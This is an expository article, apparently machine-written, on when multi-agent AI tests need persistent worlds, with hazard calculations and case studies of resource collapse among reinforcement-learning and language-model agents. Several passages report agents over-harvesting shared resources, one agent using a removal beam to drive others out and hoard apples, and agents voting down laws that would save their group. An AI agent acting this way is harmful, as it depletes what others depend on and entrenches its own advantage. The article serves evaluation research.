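# Persistent versus episodic worlds for revealing long-run failures among many AI agents

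## Episodes, resets and persistent worlds

A multi-agent environment is a setting, usually simulated, in which several artificial agents act at the same time and each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. Researchers use these environments to train agents and to look for failures that no test of a single agent could produce, such as the over-harvesting of a shared resource. Some of the agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Others are language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions through tools and keeps notes between steps.

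Most tests of either kind run for a fixed number of steps and then restore the starting state. There are good reasons to do this, but it limits what a test can reveal, because anything that takes longer than one run to develop starts over each time.

### The parts of a multi-agent test

In a simple example world, four agents live on a grid of a hundred tiles, twenty of which hold food. The *state* of this world is its complete description at one moment: which tiles hold food, where each agent stands, how hungry it is and what it carries. Each agent sees only part of the state, such as the tiles within three steps of it, and that part is its *observation*. It then chooses an *action*, such as moving one tile north or staying put. An agent that steps onto a food tile eats the food, leaving the tile empty. After every agent has acted, the rules of the world produce the next state, and each agent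 receives a *reward*, here one point for every step it survives. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes how the world changes with a transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A}^N \to \Delta(\mathcal{S})$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $N$ the number of agents. The function takes the current state and the actions of all $N$ agents, and gives a probability for each possible next state. No agent alone controls what happens next, so each agent's behaviour is part of every other agent's environment.

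Suppose each empty tile has a 2.5 percent chance of bearing food again at every step, the rate that Suarez, Du and colleagues chose in *Neural MMO* (2019), a simulated world modelled on online role-playing games. This example adds a harsher rule that nothing grows back once the agents eat the last food on the grid. If each of the four agents eats one unit every five steps, together they eat 0.8 units per step, while the twenty tiles can replace at most 0.5 (20 × 0.025), even when nearly all of them are empty. On average the stock falls from twenty units to about seven by step 20 and runs out around step 40.

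An *episode* is one run of an environment from a starting state to an end. The end may be a fixed step, such as step 20, or an event, such as a player winning or the last agent dying. The experimenter or the software then restores the starting state, which is called a *reset*. The *horizon* is the number of steps a test runs before it stops or resets. In the food world, every test with a horizon of 20 ends with four living agents and food still on the ground, but most tests with a horizon of 60 would end in famine. A *persistent world* continues without a reset for as long as anyone observes it, whoever enters or leaves.

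A scoring period can end without resetting the world. The theory in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) divides learning into periods of fixed length for scoring. Each period starts in the state where the previous one ended, unless a reset intervenes.

How often resets come is also a quantity that an experimenter can set. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, express it as a probability $\epsilon$:

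$$\Pr(s' \mid s,a) = \epsilon\,\rho(s') + (1-\epsilon)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The left side is the chance that state $s'$ comes next when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $P$ is that chance under the world's ordinary rules, and $\rho(s')$ is the chance that a reset puts the world in $s'$. At each step the world resets with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows its ordinary rules, so a reset comes every $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. A persistent world never resets, so $\epsilon = 0$. Sharma and colleagues put typical episodic set-ups at one reset per 100 to 1,000 steps. They thought one per 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps reasonable for a robot at work, which means a human visit every few hours or days.

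### Why resets became standard

*Leave no Trace* (2017) describes the usual training routine, in which the environment resets after each episode to a new starting state drawn from a fixed distribution. Resetting takes almost no effort in a simulator, but with a physical robot, somebody has to put the objects back by hand or program the robot to do it.

One benefit of resets is that an experimenter can repeat a trial. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of agentic AI, that simulators make rare or dangerous events repeatable and let an investigator change one condition while holding the others constant. Researchers who want worlds without resets also value this repeatability. Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell (2020) built *Jelly Bean World*, a testbed for "never-ending learning", because the one large case study of such learning used the internet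 as its environment, where an investigator could hardly change the algorithm and start over. Agents in its endless grid world may not reset and retry, but the experimenter can save the state, reload it and run the trial again.

Resets also make scores comparable. Leibo and colleagues score a population by its per-capita return, the average over agents of the total reward each can expect in an episode. This score can be used to compare two algorithms only if their episodes start alike. Without a reset, the second algorithm would start in a world already changed by what the first algorithm's agents had eaten or built.

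Resets also provide more samples. According to Sharma and colleagues, typical reinforcement learning runs through thousands or millions of trials, whereas one long history, however rich, is a single trial. Resets also get agents out of dead ends. A robot arm can push an object out of its own reach, and then no sequence of actions will bring it back. The food world reaches its dead end at the last unit of food. Further steps there teach the agents nothing, but a reset gives them another attempt.

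Learning gets harder when resets are rare. Sharma and colleagues trained a standard algorithm to control a simulated running cheetah and a simulated swimming fish, with resets at intervals ranging from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply as the intervals grew. Changing how the algorithm estimated future reward restored the cheetah's performance but did not help the fish, which had to leave the goal after reaching it before it could practise again. On a harder task, in which a robot arm inserts a peg, an algorithm with frequent resets scored 1.00, the maximum, while the best of four algorithms with rare resets scored 0.02.

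Sharma and colleagues explain that frequent resets keep an agent close to the starting and goal states, while an agent without them wanders far from both. When they tested finished policies on a table-top task from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 percent of its performance; two trained without them lost 2 percent and 14.3 percent. These were single robots on short tasks, so the percentages don't measure effects on populations. But the mechanism is still a concern when testing populations, because a depleted or bitterly divided world is also far from the starting state.

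### Four things that can persist

Several parts of a test can persist, and an experimenter can keep some of them and reset the rest. The first is the physical world, including the terrain, the food and anything standing on the ground. The second is what the agents remember or have learned. The third is which agents are in the population. The fourth is the agents' shared products, such as rules, tools and accumulated wealth, which can outlast the agents who made them.

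*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), a test in which language-model characters play out social scenes, keeps the characters' memories between episodes but resets nearly everything else, and no physical world persists. Each pair of characters goes through forty episodes in a row, with a new scene each time, and remembers all the earlier ones. In some scenes, one character must persuade the other to donate to a charity, and someone who gave last time may be less willing to give again. That reluctance could not arise if each scene began with blank memories.

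*TerraLingua* (Paolo and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse arrangement, in which agents are constantly replaced while the world persists. Its language-model agents live on a grid for at most 100 steps, need food to survive and can produce offspring. They can also leave written texts on the grid, which can remain after the agents that wrote them die. The study also varied one kind of persistence at a time. In one condition, agents received a record of the last twenty steps instead of only the last one. In another, they could write texts but not perceive or use them afterwards, so the texts still existed but could not affect other agents.

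All four persist together in the town that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built for *Emergence World*, which ran for fifteen days without losing state. Its agents keep three kinds of memory and vote on proposals. A proposal with 70 percent approval takes effect irreversibly, and it can create or delete an agent, add a tool for everyone to use, or redistribute credits.

Zhu and Cai conclude that investigators should report persistence separately for each thing that can persist. They list six: the conversation, unfinished tasks, memories of past encounters, learned skills, the state of the environment, and permission to act. Because the list describes one agent and its surroundings, it omits who belongs to the population, which a test of many agents must also report. Permission to act matters because an agent whose credentials outlast its task can keep changing a system once the reasons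 for granting them no longer apply.

A world can be persistent for the agents in it even if researchers limit how long it runs and start it many times. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a study of collectives of language-model agents, distinguishes TerraLingua from many earlier systems because its environment does not reset between tasks or episodes. That is true within a run, but Paolo and colleagues stopped every run by step 3,000, or thirty full lifespans, and started five separate runs for each condition. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) combines persistence with repeated runs more deliberately. Fifty agents with lasting memories share a world, and the investigators run such worlds repeatedly. They question archived copies of the agents outside the world so that the questions do not disturb it.

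### Persistent learners and persistent worlds

What agents have learned persists through nearly every reset, which is easy to overlook. A reinforcement-learning policy is usually a neural network, which stores what it has learned in its numerical weights. Resetting the food world restores the food but leaves the weights unchanged. After a million episodes of twenty steps each, the learner has twenty million steps of experience, but none in a world older than twenty steps. Over that training, its agents might well learn to race each other to the food more and more aggressively without ever encountering an empty grid.

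Change across training episodes therefore differs from change within an episode, and the two best-known benchmarks in this area handle them differently. Suarez and colleagues, who introduced Neural MMO in 2019, complained that popular game benchmarks set a "narrow, episodic" task for a small, fixed number of players, and described their own environment as persistent. Agents keep entering it, compete for food and water, and die. When an agent dies, its policy is kept for later agents and continues to learn from the experience of agents across a hundred worlds.

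Melting Pot, the suite that Leibo and colleagues published in 2021, tests agents after training. Each of its more than 80 scenarios places them in a familiar setting with unfamiliar co-players. Their weights stay fixed during the test, but the agents can still respond to earlier events in the episode because their policies take in the history of their observations.

Language-model agents usually have frozen weights. *TerraLingua* points out that any growth in the complexity of their behaviour then has to come from changes in the environment they share. If a reset wipes their notes and texts along with the map, nothing of the run is left, whereas a reinforcement learner would keep its training.

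The distinction also applies to scoring. Sharma and colleagues separate a "deployment" score, which tests a policy from a fresh start after it has trained without resets, from a "continuing" score, which is the average reward over the agent's whole life. For a cleaning robot, the first measures how well it cleans a messy house, and the second how clean the house stays. In their experiments, a good continuing score did not reliably come with a good deployment score. A population of agents could also do well from every fresh start and still ruin any world it had to keep living in, and that failure would show up only in a continuing score.

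### Four candidate failures

Short episodes might hide four failures in particular. *Resource collapse* is the irreversible depletion of a common-pool resource, which is a stock that regrows but that its many users can exhaust. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) uses the term "tragedy of the commons" for collapse caused by self-interested harvesting. In an *arms race*, each side's gain in strength or skill prompts the other to add more, which puts a growing burden on both. *Entrenched dominance* is a lead in wealth, territory or power that itself prevents rivals and newcomers from displacing the leader. *Population drift* is a change in a population's typical behaviour caused by agents arriving and leaving, by selection or by copying, even if no single agent changes.

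Perhaps not all four need a persistent world. The famine in the food world needs a horizon of only about forty steps, and two learners can continue an arms race through changes to their weights even if their world resets every minute. Akkil and colleagues hold that behavioural drift and some other population dynamics emerge only over time. Yet they report that their five worlds had visibly diverged within the first week of the fifteen days, which suggests that early signs may sometimes replace a full run. They ran only one world for each population, too few to show how reliable such signs are.

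There are therefore two separate questions. The first is which failures an observer can see only when the world, its inhabitants and their possessions persist. The second is whether tests with resets miss those failures systematically, so that repeating the same short test a thousand more times would not reveal them.

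## Deciding whether a failure needs a persistent world

Twenty-step tests of the food world never show its famine, however many an investigator runs, but a sixty-step test usually does. Many other long-run failures don't need a long-lived world. Whether one does depends on its *hazard*, the chance that the failure occurs in the next step, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard stays constant, a batch of short runs reveals the failure as often as one long run with the same total number of steps, and the short runs can go in parallel. Resets make a failure harder to find when its hazard grows as the world ages.

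### How a reset hides a failure

A test may stop too early to show a failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the faults in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through its run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67 percent of the run. If all these runs had stopped halfway, at least half of them would have contained the fault but not the symptom. The gap is somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues dated each symptom to the step that delivered the failing answer or to the end of the run. They also found that 72 percent of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. An investigator who inspects the state instead of waiting for the outcome can therefore catch some slow failures in a short run. In the food world, anyone who records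 the stock as well as the deaths can predict the famine by step 20.

A reset also repairs whatever the agents have broken. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the clearest measurements of this, which come from single coding agents. In the ChainSWE benchmark, an agent fixes a series of bugs in one code base. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when each came with a correct copy of the code, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when given the correct copy. The gap was wider in SWE-Milestone, which sets larger development tasks. Agents scored about 80 percent or higher when they started each task from a clean snapshot, but the best score was 38 percent when their changes carried over between tasks.

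A reset can erase useful state as well as damage. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on long data-analysis tasks, found that resetting the code environment partway through helped on tasks where agents had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where they had been doing well. Chance would produce part of that pattern, since the study sorted the tasks by the same scores it then compared with the reset results. Still, populations can also build up good habits that a reset would erase. In the million-step grid world of *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, overpopulation brought the food close to extinction, and the scarcity then favoured agents that foraged sustainably. A test that ended during the crash would have missed the recovery.

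Frozen co-players, such as those in Melting Pot's tests, hide failures in a different way. Suppose one agent in the food world finds a way to keep the others away from the food. If the others can't learn, they can respond only in ways their policies already contain, so the investigator sees the start of an arms race but no newly learned responses. A longer run doesn't help, because the co-players' policies never change.

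Some failures, such as established agents shutting out newcomers or a population drifting as its members are replaced, can occur only in worlds where agents arrive and leave. The grid-world study tested one effect of arrivals directly. It placed evolved agents in a small test world with plenty of food, and compared trials in which they could reproduce with trials in which they could not. When new agents began to appear, after 20 steps, consumption rose by a statistically significant amount, although the group later slowed down again. Because this effect required newcomers but hardly any history, a short test that allowed reproduction was enough to show it.

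Even where nothing resets, the way an agent learns can make distant events disappear. Most reinforcement learners maximise a *discounted return*, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number just below one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has weight 0.37 and a reward 1,000 steps away has weight 0.00004. Suarez and colleagues used this value in Neural MMO, where agents earn one point for each step they stay alive. At the start, an endless life is worth 100 points (1/(1 − 0.99)), of which everything after step 1,000 contributes about 0.004. A policy that maximises this return would therefore accept a famine at step 1,000 in exchange for an extra 0.01 points now.

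The famine would still happen, and an investigator watching the world would see it. But it would barely change the discounted return, so the learner would have almost no reason to avoid it, and an investigator who compared populations by that return would miss it too. Discounting may also suppress failures that require patience. If seizing control of the food supply lowers reward now and raises it 1,000 steps later, learners with $\gamma = 0.99$ have little incentive to try it, and their restraint is not evidence of how more patient agents would behave. Suarez and colleagues also got good performance without discounting, but found training less stable.

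### Ten short episodes or one long run

The choice between short and long runs comes down to a calculation. Let the chance that a world gets through its first $t$ steps without the failure be

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/1000)^k}$$

The number $k$ sets how the hazard changes with age. For this curve the hazard per step is approximately

$$h(t) = \frac{k}{1000}\left(\frac{t}{1000}\right)^{k-1}$$

When $k = 1$, the hazard is one in a thousand at every step. The hazard rises as the world gets older if $k > 1$ and falls if $k < 1$.

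An investigator with a budget of 1,000 steps could spend it on one long run or on ten episodes of 100 steps, each from a fresh start. The long run shows the failure with probability $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63.2 percent, whatever the value of $k$. Each short episode escapes the failure with probability $e^{-(0.1)^k}$. All ten escape it with that probability raised to the tenth power, so at least one shows the failure with probability

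$$1 - e^{-10 \times (0.1)^k} = 1 - e^{-10^{\,1-k}}$$

| $k$ | Hazard at step 100 | Hazard at step 1,000 | Ten episodes of 100 steps show the failure | One run of 1,000 steps shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 95.8% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 0.000004 | 0.004 | 0.1% | 63.2% |

With a constant hazard, the two tests do equally well. With $k = 0.5$, the short episodes do better because the hazard is highest at the start, and they provide ten starts. This could happen when agents are most likely to clash before they settle into a routine. With $k = 4$, the hazard grows a thousandfold between step 100 and step 1,000, as it might when damage accumulates, and the short episodes reveal almost no failures. Matching the long run would take 10,000 short episodes, or a million steps.

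Resets therefore hide failures whose hazard grows with history. They do not hide long-run failures in general.

A failure can take many rounds to appear without depending on what happened in earlier rounds. GovSim is a game in which five language-model agents harvest from a shared resource that regrows each round. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended it from 12 rounds to 120. Under the paper's proposed method, half the runs in one scenario had collapsed by round 12, and half the runs in another by round 28. The stock held steady in ordinary rounds because the agents took almost exactly the half that would grow back. Then, in a single round, they mistakenly divided up the whole stock and took nearly all of it. If every round carries the same risk of that mistake, a median of 28 rounds implies about a 2.4 percent chance of collapse per round, and 28 separate one-round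 games would expose the problem as often as one game of 28 rounds. The constant risk is inferred from the steady stock and was not measured in the paper, but it suggests trying many short games first.

The age in the calculation is the time since whatever makes the failure more likely was last reset. If grudges make it more likely, and each reset changes the scene but keeps the agents' memories, as in LIFELONG SOTOPIA, the hazard keeps rising through every reset. An investigator studying grudges can therefore keep those resets.

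The table also leaves out how much each test reveals about the failure rate. One long run gives at most one failure time, and a world that survives 1,000 steps could be safe or could have survived by chance. At $k = 1$ or below, ten independent episodes are usually the better choice.

Peng and colleagues propose a related comparison for multi-stage tasks. A coding agent that completes each of four repairs 80 percent of the time should complete all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴), because it has four chances to fail. If it completes all four only 10 percent of the time, the extra failures need another explanation, such as damage from its earlier edits to the code base. Peng and colleagues measure the gap as the natural logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the observed one, here ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41.

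The same measure works for a world that ages. The prediction is the chance that ten fresh episodes all avoid the failure, and the observation is the chance that one long run avoids it. For the curve above, the measure is $1 - 10^{\,1-k}$, which is 0 at $k = 1$, about 1.0 at $k = 4$ and −2.2 at $k = 0.5$. A positive value means the long run fails more often than the short runs predict. Peng and colleagues caution that such a gap does not identify its cause and is meaningful only when both tests use the same agents, budgets and information.

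### Do hazards rise or fall in practice?

The evidence on AI agents is disputed, and it concerns single agents working on finite tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord assumed a constant hazard, modelling a task as a long sequence of small subtasks that each have the same independent chance of ending the attempt. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the hazard probably falls during a task.

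Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the data behind this conclusion cannot support it. The data show how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. If half of a batch of worlds have a constant hazard of one in 100 per step and the other half one in 10,000, most of the fragile worlds fail within a few hundred steps. The survivors are then nearly all robust, so the hazard of the batch falls although no single world has become safer. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied between tasks, and the fitted curve gave $k = 0.53$. An investigator who pooled failure times from unlike worlds could make the same error and conclude that short episodes were enough.

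Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. In Zhao's model, the chance that two independent runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length $2^{1/k}t$. That length is $2t$ when the hazard is constant ($k = 1$), $4t$ when it falls with $k = 0.5$, and $1.19t$ when it rises with $k = 4$. Zhao applied this to public data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and found no AI model for which the data showed a falling hazard. For the five most capable AI models in the older of two data releases, runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard.

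The newer release gave a less consistent result. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people directly, none of the ten most capable models showed a rising hazard. Even the positive results have another possible explanation. METR's data measure a task's length by the time a person would need, and the difficulty for an AI agent may grow faster than that time does. This would look the same as a hazard that rises while the agent works. Zhao concludes that deciding between these explanations would take observations of the same task at several lengths. A persistent world provides such observations as it runs, since the investigator can watch the same world at step 100 and at step 1,000. But a designer still cannot apply a value of $k$ estimated from coding agents to a population. A better guide is whether the suspected failure involves something building up that makes the next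 step more dangerous.

### Three classes of failure

*Short-episode failures* appear in ordinary tests from a fresh start. Their hazard is constant or falling, or it rises so quickly that the dangerous period fits within the horizon. The slips in GovSim probably belong here, and so do many planning errors. Wang and colleagues judged that in 56 of their 95 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would repeat if their earlier state were restored. A persistent world adds little besides expense to the study of such failures.

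*Seeded-start failures* appear in short episodes only if the investigator starts from a late or damaged state. A twenty-step test of the food world that starts with five units of food usually ends in famine, because the stock runs out around step 14. The investigator has to know what sort of damage matters, but doesn't need to know what caused it. In tests of language-model agents, the seed can be a piece of text, such as an invented history. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment with repeated social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. Replacing the agents' record of past rounds with an invented record of cooperation of the same length restored much of their cooperation.

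However, a seeded start can mislead if it reproduces the scarcity of a long run without the agents' adaptations to it. In the grid-world study, 9 of 50 agents sampled from the end of the run had learned to leave food alone when it was plentiful and take more of it when it was scarce. A run seeded with scarce food and untrained agents would therefore test a combination that the long run never produced. The comparison of persistent and reset runs covers how to build a seeded start that avoids this problem.

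Revealing *history-dependent failures* requires running the history itself, because nobody knows in advance which late state to seed. The grid world began with random neural networks and plentiful food. After about 200,000 steps, slow-moving agents that waited beside patches of food became more common, as did agents that travelled long distances. Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, when food and population grew too fast, and the investigators had to adjust the settings to find a stable world. Nobody could have specified a late state of this world beforehand, because it consisted of thousands of evolved networks, each in a particular place among patches of food that their ancestors had grazed.

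In principle, even failures in this last class are seeded-start failures, because a complete copy of the late state would fail in the same way as the original. The rules of a simulated world depend only on its present state and the agents' present actions, so history can matter only through what it leaves behind, such as depleted ground, memories, network weights and the membership of the population. But the investigator needs a late state to copy. The number of possible late states is enormous, most of them would never arise, and running the world is often the only practical way to find the ones that do.

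Once a long run has reached such a state, the investigator can save that state and start as many short episodes from it as the budget allows. The failure then moves into the seeded-start class. A failure's class therefore depends on what investigators know as well as on how the failure works, and a single persistent run may be worth doing even if every later experiment is short.

### Failures that a known ending creates

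Resets can also produce failures that an endless world would not have. If agents know which round is the last, holding back in that round saves nothing for later, so each does best by taking whatever is left. An agent that expects this has less reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning can spread the breakdown to earlier rounds. Yuan and colleagues note that in a fishing game of fixed and known length, the best play is to empty the resource in the final rounds. Such depletion is a product of the test and is not evidence about a fishery with no closing date.

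After thousands of episodes of equal length, a reinforcement learner can learn to act differently near the end without being told when the episode will end, provided its observations or memory let it count steps.

A random ending keeps agents from knowing which round is last, but it brings discounting back. If the world has a 1 percent chance of ending after each step, a reward 100 steps away arrives only 37 percent of the time, and an agent that maximises its expected reward weighs the future exactly as a learner with $\gamma = 0.99$ does. The chance of ending therefore has to be small compared with the expected failure time. A more direct way to check whether the ending causes a breakdown is to run the same world with two different announced endings. If the breakdown moves from round 45 to round 95 when the announced end moves from 50 to 100, it is a response to the ending, but if it stays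 near round 45, it probably has a cause within the world.

### A checklist

1. Define the failure as something measurable in the state, such as the stock of food or one agent's share of the wealth, and record that quantity throughout.
2. Ask what has to build up before the failure becomes likely. If the reset leaves that thing alone, keep the resets.
3. If the failure involves adaptation or newcomers, let co-players learn and agents come and go before making the runs longer.
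4. Compare the learners' discount factor with the expected failure time, and judge the result by undiscounted outcomes.
5. Run many short episodes from fresh starts. If the failure appears, a persistent world is not needed to reveal it.
6. If it does not appear, begin short episodes from the most plausible damaged states.
7. If nobody can say which states those are, run the persistent world, more than once, and save its state along the way.
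8. Hide or vary the ending, and set aside any failure that moves with it.

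## Testing for slow resource collapse

A stock can shrink for a long time before it runs out, so a persistent world seems the natural way to test for resource collapse. Whether a short test would also catch it depends on how fast the stock regrows and what the investigator records.

### A stock that falls slowly

Suppose a group shares a fishery that can hold 100 units of fish. In each round the stock $S$ changes by

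$$\Delta S = 0.2\,S\left(1 - \frac{S}{100}\right) - h$$

where $h$ is the group's total harvest and the first term is regrowth. A full fishery has no room for more fish and an empty one has nothing left to breed, so regrowth is zero at both ends. It peaks at 5 units per round when the stock is 50, which makes 5 the largest harvest the fishery can sustain. The table starts from a full stock, holds the harvest fixed and treats time as continuous.

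| Harvest per round | Stock after 12 rounds | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 73 | Settles near 57 |
| 5.1 | 72 | Empty near round 202 |
| 5.5 | 69 | Empty near round 80 |
| 6 | 66 | Empty near round 51 |
| 10 | 28 | Empty near round 16 |

A 12-round test would count all five groups as survivors, even the one taking twice the sustainable harvest. Only a harvest of about 12 would empty the fishery before the test ended. Repeating the test doesn't help, because nothing in this model is random. A thousand runs at a harvest of 5.5 would all end with a stock of 69. The hazard is zero until about round 80, when collapse becomes certain.

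For any fixed harvest above 5, the time to collapse is

$$T = \frac{2}{0.002\,a}\arctan\frac{50}{a}, \qquad a = \sqrt{500\,(h-5)}$$

When the excess is small, cutting it to a quarter roughly doubles $T$. The stock stays near 50 for most of that time, where regrowth almost matches the harvest.

An investigator can predict the collapse by comparing the harvest with regrowth, but the right regrowth figure to use depends on the stock. At round 12, the group taking 4.9 has a regrowth of 3.9, and the group taking 5.5 has a regrowth of 4.3. Both are taking more than grows back, because any harvest lowers a full stock at first, but only the second group's harvest exceeds the peak regrowth of 5. Once the stock is below 50, regrowth falls along with it, and the current regrowth becomes the limit. A harvest of 4.9 is safe from a full stock, but from a stock of 40, where regrowth is 4.8, it empties the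 fishery in about 52 rounds.

If nobody knows the regrowth curve, the investigator can estimate it by adding each round's harvest to the change in stock. A 12-round run with a harvest of 5.5 per round never takes the stock below 69, so it provides no direct measurement of regrowth at 50, where it peaks. Short episodes started at stocks of 80, 60, 40 and 20 would cover the range and show how much the agents take at each level. If the harvest is above regrowth at every level on the way down, the stock will run out. This forecast assumes that agents respond only to the current stock. It can fail if they also respond to old grievances, or if their numbers change, as in the evolving grid world.

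*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of language-model agents sharing a resource, also argues for measuring how far a group departs from a feasible path that would sustain the resource. It calculates what a single planner controlling everyone's use could have achieved. This baseline matters because a collapse that no policy could have prevented is not evidence of bad policies.

Survival can also make agents look more restrained than they are. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained up to 64 reinforcement learners on a simulated fishery and called a strategy sustainable if the stock lasted 500 steps. Catches in their model rise with both fishing effort and the size of the stock. They proved that the fish survive even if everyone fishes at full effort, provided that the unfished stock is larger than

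$$\frac{e^{r} N E_{\max}}{2\,(e^{r}-1)}$$

where $r$ is the growth rate, $N$ the number of agents and $E_{\max}$ the maximum effort of each. With $r$ and $E_{\max}$ both at 1, that is about 0.79 units per agent. Just above this limit, agents with no restraint pass the survival test while the stock stays low and catches are poor. Just below it, the stock can shrink so slowly that it outlasts the test. At 1 percent per step, a stock takes more than 900 steps to fall to a ten-thousandth of its size. Danassis and colleagues themselves attribute small gaps between their simulations and the formula partly to the finite episodes.

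An experiment with people had the same difficulty. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) had groups of four play a game in which a manager hands out money from a common pool and each player decides how much to return. Returned money grows by 40 percent. One manager was a trained AI policy, and another gave each player a share proportional to what that player had last returned. At least one player was still active in the 40th and final round in 65 percent of the AI-managed games and 60 percent of the proportional ones, a difference of two games out of 40. But among the games that lasted to the end, all four players were still active in 55 percent of the AI-managed games and none of the proportional ones. Simulated players trained to imitate the human ones lasted an average of 271 rounds under the AI manager and 105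 under the proportional one. These averages extrapolate well beyond the 40 rounds that people played, so they are weaker evidence than the count of active players.

### Collapse within an episode

Training with resets can still reveal a tragedy of the commons if the resource collapses quickly enough. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, placed twelve independent learners on a grid where apples grow in patches. The chance that an apple reappears at a given spot depends on how many others lie within a radius of two tiles:

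| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| More than 4 | 0.1 |

If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. The target loses no points but can't collect apples while it is away.

Perolat and colleagues describe three phases of training. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents harvested poorly and apples stayed plentiful. The agents then improved until, at the worst point, they stripped the map of apples about 500 steps into each episode and collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, harvests recovered and eventually slightly passed their original level, because the agents had learned to fire a beam at one another. With some agents always out of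 the game, fewer were harvesting at once and the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

The collapse was visible because it took 500 steps and each episode lasted 1,000. But episodic training may have exaggerated how readily a population recovers from collapse. Each episode started with a full set of apples, so the agents could ruin the map hundreds of times and still learn from the next episode. Without resets, the first complete depletion would have been permanent, and the third phase might never have begun.

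Exclusion was the other way to sustain a harvest. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, since it bore all the losses from overharvesting. When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it learned to drive the others out of a territory and keep the apples there healthy, while the others generally depleted the rest of the map. That agent also collected more apples than the others.

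When every agent had a beam, inequality depended on the map's walls. On maps whose regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to defend a region took most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but on a map with one richer region the others never caught up. On maps with more entrances or no interior walls, learning first brought no lasting lead of this kind. These leads lasted through many resets because they came from the agents' learned policies, which were not reset with the apples and positions.

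Perolat and colleagues measure sustainability as the average time at which agents collect rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that stops halfway scores about 250. If the harvest falls steadily by a fifth over the episode, the score drops only to about 481. The measure works well for detecting rapid depletion, but an investigator looking for slow depletion should also record the resource stock.

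### GovSim and its twelve rounds

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of this kind for language-model agents. Five agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that factories pollute, and the arithmetic is the same in all three. The shared pool starts at 100 units. Each month the agents privately choose how much to take, and what remains doubles, up to a maximum of 100. They then see what everyone took and discuss it. The game ends after twelve months, or earlier if the pool falls below 5 units. The pool stays steady if the agents together take half of it, which is ten units each when it is full.

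Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested exhausted the resource, often in the first month, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 percent. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirmed the pattern in the fishery. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months, but GPT-4o-mini and every Qwen model tested failed. The study attributes the earliest collapses mainly to the order of play, since agents make their first harvest before they can talk.

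A later paper, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), let the five agents sharing a fishery write and vote on their own laws. They could fine overharvesters, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of groups that survived with all five members by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when harvests could not feed all five. Agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but voted those laws down.

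Twelve rounds are more adequate for GovSim than for the slow fishery, because GovSim's pool regrows so fast. The doubling that restores the pool after each harvest also doubles any shortfall. If the group takes a fixed 51 units a round, one more than the pool can sustain, the pool falls from 100 to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, and the sixth harvest empties it.

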